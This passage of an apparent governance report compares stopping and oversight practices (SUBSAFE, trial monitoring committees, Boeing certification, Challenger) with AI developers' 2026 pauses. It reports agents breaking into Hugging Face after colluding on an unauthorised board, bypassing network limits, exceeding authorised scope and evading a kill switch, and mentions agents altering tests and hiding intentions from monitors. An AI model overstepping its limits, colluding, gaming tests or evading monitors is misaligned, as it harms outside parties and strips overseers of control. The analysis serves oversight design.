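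Running three million tasks is feasible, since a thousand agents working in parallel would finish in three weeks if each task took ten minutes. Checking the records is harder. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 125 working years, so developers have to rely on automated monitors. If a monitor catches only half of the unauthorised actions, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million slight variations on 500 tasks provide much less evidence than three million different tasks. An agent that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. Because further training can change a model's behaviour, the developer can't assume that trials of one version count towards the next.

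### AI harms that could have a budget

The judgements below apply the same three conditions to AI.

| Harm | Suitable for a budget? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops halfway through a task | Yes | It is common, easy to detect, and the user can try again |
| The model refuses a harmless request | Yes | It is common and cheap to put right, though people have to check a sample |
| A programming agent alters a test so that faulty code passes | Partly | Developers can sample for it, but will miss the cleverest cases |
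| The agent sends private data to a stranger | No | Nobody can get the data back |
| Agents attack another company's computers, as in the Hugging Face incident | No | One case is too many, and the victim never agreed to the risk |
| The model gives useful help with a biological weapon | No | It is rare and irreversible, and the developer may never find out |
| The model hides its intentions from its monitors | No | The failure itself spoils the count |

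For the harms that can't have a budget, a developer could set a budget for warning signs. For example, if the sealed environment in which agents work blocks an attempt to reach a forbidden server, no harm has occurred, and such attempts may be frequent enough to count. The training and safety teams could agree that if more than one task in 10,000 produces a blocked attempt, the agents lose network access until the training team has found the cause.

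That rule would need the same neutral measurement as Google's. Safety staff should control the monitor and keep its results out of training, because a model penalised for getting caught could learn to hide what it does, as could one penalised for its written reasoning. They should also test the monitor regularly with deliberate violations, since a report of no attempts could mean that the monitor is broken.

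No AI developer seems to have published an error budget for its agents' unauthorised actions, though some may use one internally. The closest thing is OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, which call for thresholds on how often models recognise tests. As with an error budget, teams set the threshold before they see the result. But the threshold only determines when a team must stop. It includes no allowance that the team can use to move faster, so developers have less reason to police each other.

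A harm with a budget of zero needs a rule like this, where a single confirmed case stops the work. Google's developers can resume releases once enough time has passed without serious failures. But after an agent has attacked another company, a month without another attack is weak evidence that continuing is safe, so somebody has to decide when the work may resume.

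## Giving someone the power to stop: submarines, clinical trials and AI training runs

The manager who decides whether to halt a project is usually also responsible for its deadline. The US Navy and the drug industry each took part of that decision away from the manager. AI developers halted work several times in 2026, but the people who could order a halt also ran the companies.

### The loss of USS Thresher

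On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and let the sea into the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

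The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on the condition that the tests not delay the ship. About 20 joints, or 14%, were substandard. The ship still sailed, although more than 400 of its joints would have been substandard if the rest were similar.

### Keeping water out and getting back to the surface

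The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. It covers only whether a submarine keeps water out and whether it can recover and surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that this narrow scope makes the programme's strictness practical, because shipyards have to apply the extra rigour only where it can save the ship.

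Within that boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction and testing on the basis of "objective quality evidence", meaning records of observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. For a weld in high-strength steel, the shipyard needs a qualified welding procedure and proof that the welder is qualified to use it, and it must keep its measuring instruments calibrated. The people who do the work and the people who check it sign for it. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy will not certify work without such evidence, however skilled the worker or good the result.

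Leveson adds that the Navy does not accept probability estimates as evidence here, because usually nobody can verify them. Aircraft engineers do use such estimates, and have to guard against assuming that two failures are more independent than they are. As the launch date approaches, a missing weld record is much harder to dispute than an estimate. But a submarine can have complete records and still have a hazard that nobody thought to write a requirement for.

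Certification also has to remain valid after repairs. When mechanics open a certified system, they start a new record of the work and the standard it must meet. Everyone who authorises, performs or checks the work signs the record.

### Three offices, and what happens when they disagree

The Navy divides responsibility for SUBSAFE among three offices that do not report to one another on these questions.

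The programme manager runs the building or overhaul of a submarine and answers for its cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority, made up of engineers with formal warrants for particular subjects, sets the technical standards and decides whether to allow exceptions. The safety and quality office runs the safety programme, audits the organisations that do the work, and can challenge the other two over compliance.

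Suppose a shipyard discovers that a valve already fitted to a submarine is made of the wrong alloy, and that replacing it would take four months. Even if the programme manager is convinced that the valve is strong enough, she can't accept it without a waiver. The engineer who holds the warrant for that kind of part identifies the risk, discusses it with her and the safety office, then approves or refuses the waiver. If they still disagree about the technical requirement, the Navy's ship design and engineering directorate decides. If the waiver is refused, she can replace the valve or choose another option that the technical authority has already approved, but she can't approve a new one herself.

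A manager who decided on exceptions for her own ship would be weighing a delay, for which she would be blamed, against a danger to the crew. A standing technical office can also spot requests that recur across ships. The manager sees only her own ship's waivers, whereas the engineer responsible for valves can notice that a fourth ship is asking for the same one.

At the end of construction or a major overhaul, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices in the room. Each of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The official has to confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent. For a new submarine, this official heads the Navy's submarine-building organisation, so he has his own reasons to want the ship finished, but the technical and safety offices have already endorsed the evidence he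 receives. The Navy reviews the submarine again after sea trials, before it allows unrestricted operations.

NASA, which had been comparing practices with the Navy since 2002, later set up technical authorities of its own.

### The record and the complacency

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, while Leveson counted 15. Since 1963 the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion, in May 1968, with 99 men. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, reports that no certified submarine has been lost since the programme began.

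The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat more effective than it was, because submarines were already becoming safer. Of the 15 losses on Leveson's list, 12 came by the end of 1944 and only three in the following 19 years, or about one every six years. At that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about eight more submarines by 2011, when Leveson published her book. Better designs, better training and the absence of another world war may explain part of the difference.

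An accident in 2005 is better evidence about the programme itself. USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died and the bow was badly damaged, but the submarine did not flood. Its crew, like Thresher's, needed the emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks. The system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

The Navy's leadership could override SUBSAFE, as it did with the submarine Scorpion. According to Leveson, Cold War pressure to keep submarines at sea led the Chief of Naval Operations to allow a shortened overhaul and postpone the SUBSAFE inspections, which the programme manager had no power to waive. The inspections might not have saved the ship, since the most likely cause was one of its own torpedoes exploding on board, and Sullivan also thought that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

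By the mid-1980s, the programme was in trouble, although it had not lost a certified submarine. The Navy ordered a full review in 1984, and in 1985 it made the safety and quality office an independent organisation. The present balance between three offices therefore began more than 20 years after SUBSAFE did. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 gave the review more urgency. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and people who had begun to treat standards as goals.

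Until then, auditors had examined individual ships. Afterwards they also audited shipyards and the Navy's headquarters, including its most senior managers. About 80% of a typical audit team comes from other sites that do SUBSAFE work, so the auditors know the tricks people use. The programme's leaders name ignorance, arrogance and complacency as their biggest problems. Every year, staff from apprentices to admirals attend training on Thresher and hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

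In 2003 Sullivan raised a more ordinary worry, about staffing. The Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had gained only 300 overall, and further cuts made him doubt that his organisation could go on overseeing the work properly. Engineers who can refuse a waiver need the time and knowledge to examine it.

### Keeping the drug company in the dark

Unlike a submarine, which stays in port until the three offices agree that it is ready, a clinical trial keeps running unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, so somebody has to keep looking at the results. The company that pays for the trial, known as the sponsor, is a poor choice for this job because its managers might change what the trial measures or how they analyse the results if they saw the new drug falling behind. The trial's doctors are a poor choice too, because if they saw an early trend they might start steering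 certain patients away from the trial.

In large trials of serious diseases, sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee. The FDA's 2006 guidance recommends at least three members, usually specialists in the disease and at least one statistician. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve, nor should anyone who stands to gain financially from the result. An independent statistician prepares a report in two parts. The sponsor can read the open part, which covers matters such as recruitment and drop-outs. Only the committee and the statistician should see the closed part, which compares the patients on the new drug with the others.

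The committee has a written charter, ideally from before the trial starts, and agrees on a stopping plan with the sponsor before anyone sees how the treatment groups compare. It can also recommend smaller changes, such as lowering the dose or excluding a vulnerable group. But the committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision to stop, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024), a law firm's summary of newer draft guidance. That draft, the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still not in force in July 2026.

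### Why the stopping rule comes first

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatments were really equal, is below 5%. That limit assumes they look at the data only once.

Suppose a committee looks at a trial's results five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first p-value below 5%. If each look used only new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The true figure is lower because each look also includes the patients from earlier ones. A 1978 paper, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 14% for five looks, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also gives 14% for four interim looks and a final one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation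 and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, gives 19% for five interim analyses, which seems to be a slip, since that is the figure for ten.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, show how such a false alarm arises. They simulated a trial of two treatments that each worked for 30% of patients. With 143 patients in each group, one treatment had worked for 45 patients and the other for 29 (p = 0.042). A committee using the 5% limit would have stopped the trial and announced a winner. By the end, with roughly 350 patients in each group, the gap was still 16 patients and the p-value had risen to 0.21.

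Statisticians avoid this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at about 5%. Three common rules for five equally spaced looks set these limits on the p-value:

| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
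| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the difference between the groups at look k of five must be at least 2.04 × √(5/k) times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. At the first look that comes to 4.56 standard errors, which makes it very hard to stop a trial on the results of a handful of early patients. At the last look it is 2.04, only slightly above the 1.96 researchers would need if they looked only once.

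The committee has to choose its stopping rule in advance because all three look reasonable once the interim results are in. Someone who hopes the drug works and has just seen a p-value of 0.01 at the second look can stop the trial under Pocock's rule but would have to continue it under the other two.

A stroke trial in Brazil stopped early under a rule set in advance. Doctors were testing whether removing a clot mechanically helped patients, and planned to follow 690 of them. They would stop if the first analysis, after 174 patients, gave a p-value below 0.0125 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the treatment's favour. The p-value was 0.004, so they stopped enrolling patients. The estimated benefit barely changed when they added the patients who had already enrolled but were not in that analysis.

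The rules require stronger evidence to stop a trial for benefit than for harm. The FDA considers it usually appropriate to accept weaker proof when a drug seems to be hurting people, because waiting for more certainty could expose patients in the trial to further harm. The committee may also depart from its rule, for example by recommending that a trial continue when a drug has passed the limit for benefit but a worrying side effect is emerging.

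### Torcetrapib

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. About half took it with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and the others took atorvastatin alone. Pfizer expected to follow the patients for four and a half years on average.

The monitoring committee reviewed major events every month. About a month before the trial ended, the committee told Pfizer that it saw no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Nobody at Pfizer had seen the comparison between the trial groups when, in the last week of November, an executive told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, as Patient Care Online reported.

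On Friday 1 December, the committee found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it, according to The Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). Pfizer learned of this on Saturday, told the FDA that afternoon, and ended development of the drug the same day. The median follow-up was 550 days, about a third of the planned period, according to NEJM Clinician.

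As with Vioxx, no individual doctor could have spotted the problem. About 1.1% of the patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 0.7% of the others, or about one extra death per 240 patients. If the drug had made no difference, a split as uneven as 82 deaths to 51 would turn up slightly less than once in 100 trials. That was enough evidence to stop the trial for harm, though under the O'Brien–Fleming rule it would have been far too weak to declare a benefit a third of the way through.

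Pfizer could in theory have rejected the advice, but it would have had to keep giving patients a drug after independent experts had told it that more of them were dying, and the FDA would have found out. DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006) reports that the agency fully supported the decision to halt the trial. A committee that can only recommend is powerful when a refusal would be visible and hard to defend, and both conditions depend on a regulator that the sponsor cannot avoid.

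### The Hugging Face incident

AI developers have nothing quite like this committee. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

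METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI's managers had the authority to end that test at any moment, but no one discovered who was responsible for the attack until a week after it ended. The committee in Pfizer's trial reviewed the deaths every month because that was its job.

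A stop order also needs equipment that works. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped produce its system cards, wrote after leaving that a "kill switch" had failed to stop a rogue agent in a later incident. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his argument that the company fixes problems only once they emerge. Robinson was publicly criticising OpenAI's methods, so the company might describe the incident differently. If he is right, the failure resembles the frozen pipes on Thresher, where the crew gave the correct order but the submarine did not rise. An AI developer that wanted a programme as narrow as SUBSAFE could limit it to keeping agents inside their test environment and ensuring that it can shut them down.

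### The stops of 2026

OpenAI's first pause after the attack was on Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026).

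On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It released Astra to selected customers in September.

OpenAI halted training more widely later that month. It stopped one run on 20 September, when an agent reached a public chatbot. By 25 September it had suspended all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, as well as internal use of those models with tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes the pause to the chatbot incident. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) links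 it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did so on 1 October.

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. This is the year's clearest case of a developer giving up a planned launch because of a test result.

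On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks) for several weeks. In November it delayed its next leading model.

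Neither company has published much about who gave each order. The table therefore relies partly on their published governance arrangements.

| Stop | Who decided | On what written rule | Who could have overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits internal work on Astra, August | Executives, whom the Safety Advisory Group can advise | The Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model | The chief executive or the board |
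| OpenAI pauses training before release, August | Executives | No published rule on when to pause or resume | The same people |
| OpenAI halts training and tool use, September | Executives | None when the pause began; OpenAI published its training guidelines on 28 September, during it | The same people |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Executives or the board's safety committee, which has the final say on releases | A release review, but no published limit on how often a model may exceed its authority | The committee, if executives decided |
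| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training, August | Company leaders | None that obliged it to | The chief executive or the board |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | Company leaders | None; Amodei said that no incident had forced it | The chief executive or the board |

Only the first stop clearly followed from a pre-existing rule, and even then OpenAI acted on a suspicion, before confirming the level. That was sensible. The people responsible for a submarine must also prove that it is safe, and it can be stopped without proof that it is unsafe.

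The decision to restart is a weaker point. OpenAI's condition for restarting in September was that its own executives were confident, and they were losing training time every day. METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities around then but do not appear to have had the power to delay the restart, as if the Navy's safety office had inspected a ship and the programme manager had signed the certificate.

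OpenAI's September guidelines and the safety cases it had introduced by November are closer to a written procedure. But a veto shared among executives is different from one held by an office that does not answer to them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

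The case for the change resembles Scott Alexander's argument that careful developers who hold back give up the lead to careless ones. A pledge that a company would break under pressure also falsely reassures outsiders, so a weaker but honest promise may be better.

But the new condition depends on how close the competitors are, which has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. The promise lapses in a tight race, when a developer feels the strongest pressure to cut corners. The Navy made a similar choice when it decided that rivalry with the Soviet Union justified putting off an inspection of Scorpion. Anthropic's leaders also judge for themselves whether the company has a significant lead, so they can in effect grant themselves an exception.

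The newsletter Transformer called its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). Within nine months, both companies had paused voluntarily more than once. Those decisions count in their favour and suggest that leaders can act without a rule forcing them to. But most of the pauses followed a public embarrassment, and staff at either company would have had trouble predicting what would trigger the next one.

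### A stopping rule for model tests

Repeated testing also raises the chance of error in AI releases, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time, and after each failure a team trains the model a little more and tests it again. If the model stays unsafe and the test errs independently each time, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 23%, the same as for five looks at entirely new patients. A team that releases the first version to pass is therefore more than four times as likely to release an unsafe model as it would be with a single test, even though the test hasn't changed.

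The remedy is also the same. Before the first test, the training and safety teams can agree on how many attempts to allow and how much stricter the pass mark becomes with each one. If they allow five independent attempts, and an unsafe model has a 1% chance of passing each, the chance that it passes at least once is just under 5%. Safety staff would have to log every attempt, including any that the training team calls practice runs.

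## Protecting safety judgements from schedule pressure: Boeing and NASA

Even when two teams agree on a pass mark beforehand, somebody still has to judge honestly whether the product has met it. Engineers at Boeing and NASA made these judgements under deadlines that everyone around them could see. In three disasters, 360 people died after managers with the power to act dismissed a sound objection or never heard it.

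### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on the regulator's behalf. Congress first allowed this in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule let qualified companies apply to run their own approval units. Boeing has had one since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) reports that more than 1,000 people work in it. When they approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts, they legally represent the FAA and must act independently of Boeing. But Boeing still pays them, promotes them and decides whom to lay off.

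Supporters of the arrangement say the FAA could not do the work itself. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400 and the number of Boeing engineers at 40,000 to 45,000. The FAA has usually assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers to Boeing. The people who designed a part also know best where it might fail, and an outsider would need months to learn as much. If employees handle routine approvals, the FAA's few specialists can concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous.

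That last argument only works if the specialists find out what is new or dangerous, and they depend on the manufacturer to tell them.

### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its best-selling airliner, the 737, with larger engines to compete with a new Airbus model. The engines' size and new position made the aircraft handle badly in some unusual manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

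Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what happened next from company records and interviews in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving over from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and could buy 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Anything that made the new model look different from the old one put that money at risk, because it could lead the FAA to require the training.

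In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that the company had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing said it had no obligation to share it.

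In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing feature called speed trim. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed with the plan.

At that stage MCAS worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline pilots seldom meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly at lower speeds when it was close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. On 30 March Boeing's programme leaders approved a new version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Two uncorrected activations could push the stabiliser about as far as it would go.

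Boeing should have reopened the hazard analysis after a change of that size. It had classed a false activation as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly counter it. That rating let the company rely on a single sensor. After the redesign, Boeing did not reassess the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. An international team of regulators later found that Boeing had not updated its preliminary safety assessment or its certification plans to cover low speeds.

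Hours after redesigning MCAS to make it stronger, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove mention of the system from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved this did not learn about the stronger version until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds. He told the committee that he had relied on the engineers' advice, though none of them reported to him. Boeing later gave him restricted stock for keeping to the schedule.

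The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two important safety analyses. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the stabiliser analysis to Boeing's unit, and in January 2017 it also delegated approval of the flight-control system analysis, which still needed corrections. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

Boeing denies that it hid the redesign. It told the committee that it had informed regulators about the low-speed version many times, and that FAA staff had watched it work in flight tests. The committee accepted that some communications mentioned the wider operating range but found that they gave it little emphasis. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. Boeing could therefore follow the procedure and still leave the regulator without an accurate understanding of the redesign.

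Boeing had already designed a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots tried to counter it until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft and survived because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

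### What the representatives knew

At least four of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew about the test pilot's result and did not report it. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation, the two faults that combined in both crashes. Colleagues, especially Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns, which never reached the FAA.

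In the same year, Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who replied, 39% perceived such pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. People under pressure may have been more likely to answer, or more afraid to, so the true shares could be higher or lower. The survey can't show whether the representatives who knew about MCAS kept quiet out of fear. Some may have thought that passing on a colleague's test result was not their job, and the committee noted that not every failure to do so broke FAA rules.

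The two explanations call for different remedies. Someone who is afraid needs protection from her manager, while someone who thinks a matter isn't her job needs a rule that makes it her job.

Schedule pressure was obvious. Programme leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the general manager described as an "excitement generator". In 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, asked the general manager to halt production and said the military would do so in similar circumstances. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation.

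### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law gives the FAA a say in who joins a manufacturer's approval unit and bars company supervisors from interfering with the unit's members. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, as MCAS did.

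Boeing reorganised too. In 2021 it separated the administration of its approval unit from the design engineers and business units, and the unit now belongs to the company's safety office. The law required an expert panel to check the results. Over a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews.

The panel concluded in February 2024 that the new structure had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, especially in decisions on salary and layoff order. Some engineers had been assigned a new supervisor but still answered to the old one. Their company supervisors, who influenced their pay and careers, also took part in the yearly audit of how well they did their work for the FAA. In Boeing's wider safety-reporting system, a manager could end up investigating a complaint from her own department.

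Boeing had no measurements to show the panel whether its reforms protected the unit. Product safety determined about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. FAA staff also described cases in which their managers overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the company's representatives by making agreements with Boeing without consulting either. The committee had similarly found in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, so changing reporting lines inside the manufacturer addressed only part of the problem.

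The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its statement *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The agency gave Boeing 90 days to produce an action plan, though the panel had allowed six months. In a related change, Boeing moved an internal audit team from the commercial aircraft division's quality department to the safety office, according to its *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024).

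### Boeing's powers in 2026

The FAA always left Boeing some delegated authority, but it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. FAA officials tried to restore this power in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for restoring it and had based the 787 decision on three inspections. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA held off on restoring the power.

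The FAA was more careful the next time. From September 2025, it and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA had seen comparable production quality whichever of them did the inspections (FAA, 2026), and on 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates for both models. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing made the comparison fair, since the aircraft came off the same production lines and neither side could pick the easier ones. However, Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching. The trial also tested whether they could spot a badly built aircraft, but it couldn't test whether an engineer would tell the FAA about a dangerous design that her managers wanted approved, which was the failure behind both crashes. Boeing still can't approve the designs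 of the next two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by itself.

### The night before Challenger

NASA had no outside regulator for the space shuttle. Its managers decided whether to launch, with advice from their own engineers and from contractors. One contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints between them with rubber O-rings. If hot gas got past the O-rings, it could burn through the joint.

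On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The forecast for the next morning was far colder than for any previous launch. The engineers thought that cold rubber might seal too slowly, and they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. That flight had the worst leakage past the rings that they had seen.

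NASA's managers challenged the evidence. The joint had also leaked on one launch in warm weather, and Thiokol had earlier approved it for flight without a temperature limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme for NASA, asked when Thiokol wanted him to launch, "next April?" Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued their case again but did not persuade them. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without polling the engineers, four managers decided to recommend launching, then rejoined the call.

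Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' objection. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. They showed the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which formed no clear pattern, and left out the flights without damage. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four flights launched below 65°F (18°C) had heat damage in the joints, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. This calculation overstates the evidence a little, because the commission chose the 65°F line after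 seeing the results. It would still have been much harder to dismiss than what the engineers showed, and a risk specialist might have thought of it if one had been on the call.

### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that the trouble had begun years earlier. She had expected her research to confirm something like the usual account of that evening, in which managers under pressure to launch gambled with other people's lives.

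Designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and formally recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When a later flight came back with similar damage, they could point out that it was within their experience, and when the damage was worse, they redid the analysis and widened the range they accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

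On this account, people at the teleconference behaved as they had been trained to. NASA expected numbers, and the engineers were very worried but had only weak charts to support their concern. Some of the engineers had helped to write the earlier assessments that the joint was safe. The managers treated the disagreement as something for the contractor to settle, and the procedure didn't require them to report it to their superiors.

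Some of the record reflects worse on the managers. Boisjoly had warned in writing in July 1985 that the joint could cause a catastrophe, so he at least had not come to regard the damage as normal. That summer NASA had formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, and Mulloy had waived the restriction for every flight since. Vaughan would answer that waivers were routine. That explains why a manager could sign one with a clear conscience, but not why Thiokol's executives left the engineers out of the final decision.

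Her account implies that replacing NASA's managers would not be enough, because even careful new managers would inherit a definition of "safe" that the whole organisation had gradually changed. If reckless managers had caused the disaster, replacing them could have solved the problem. NASA did replace people after 1986, so the next accident is a rough test of the two explanations.

### Columbia and a safety office that depended on its customer

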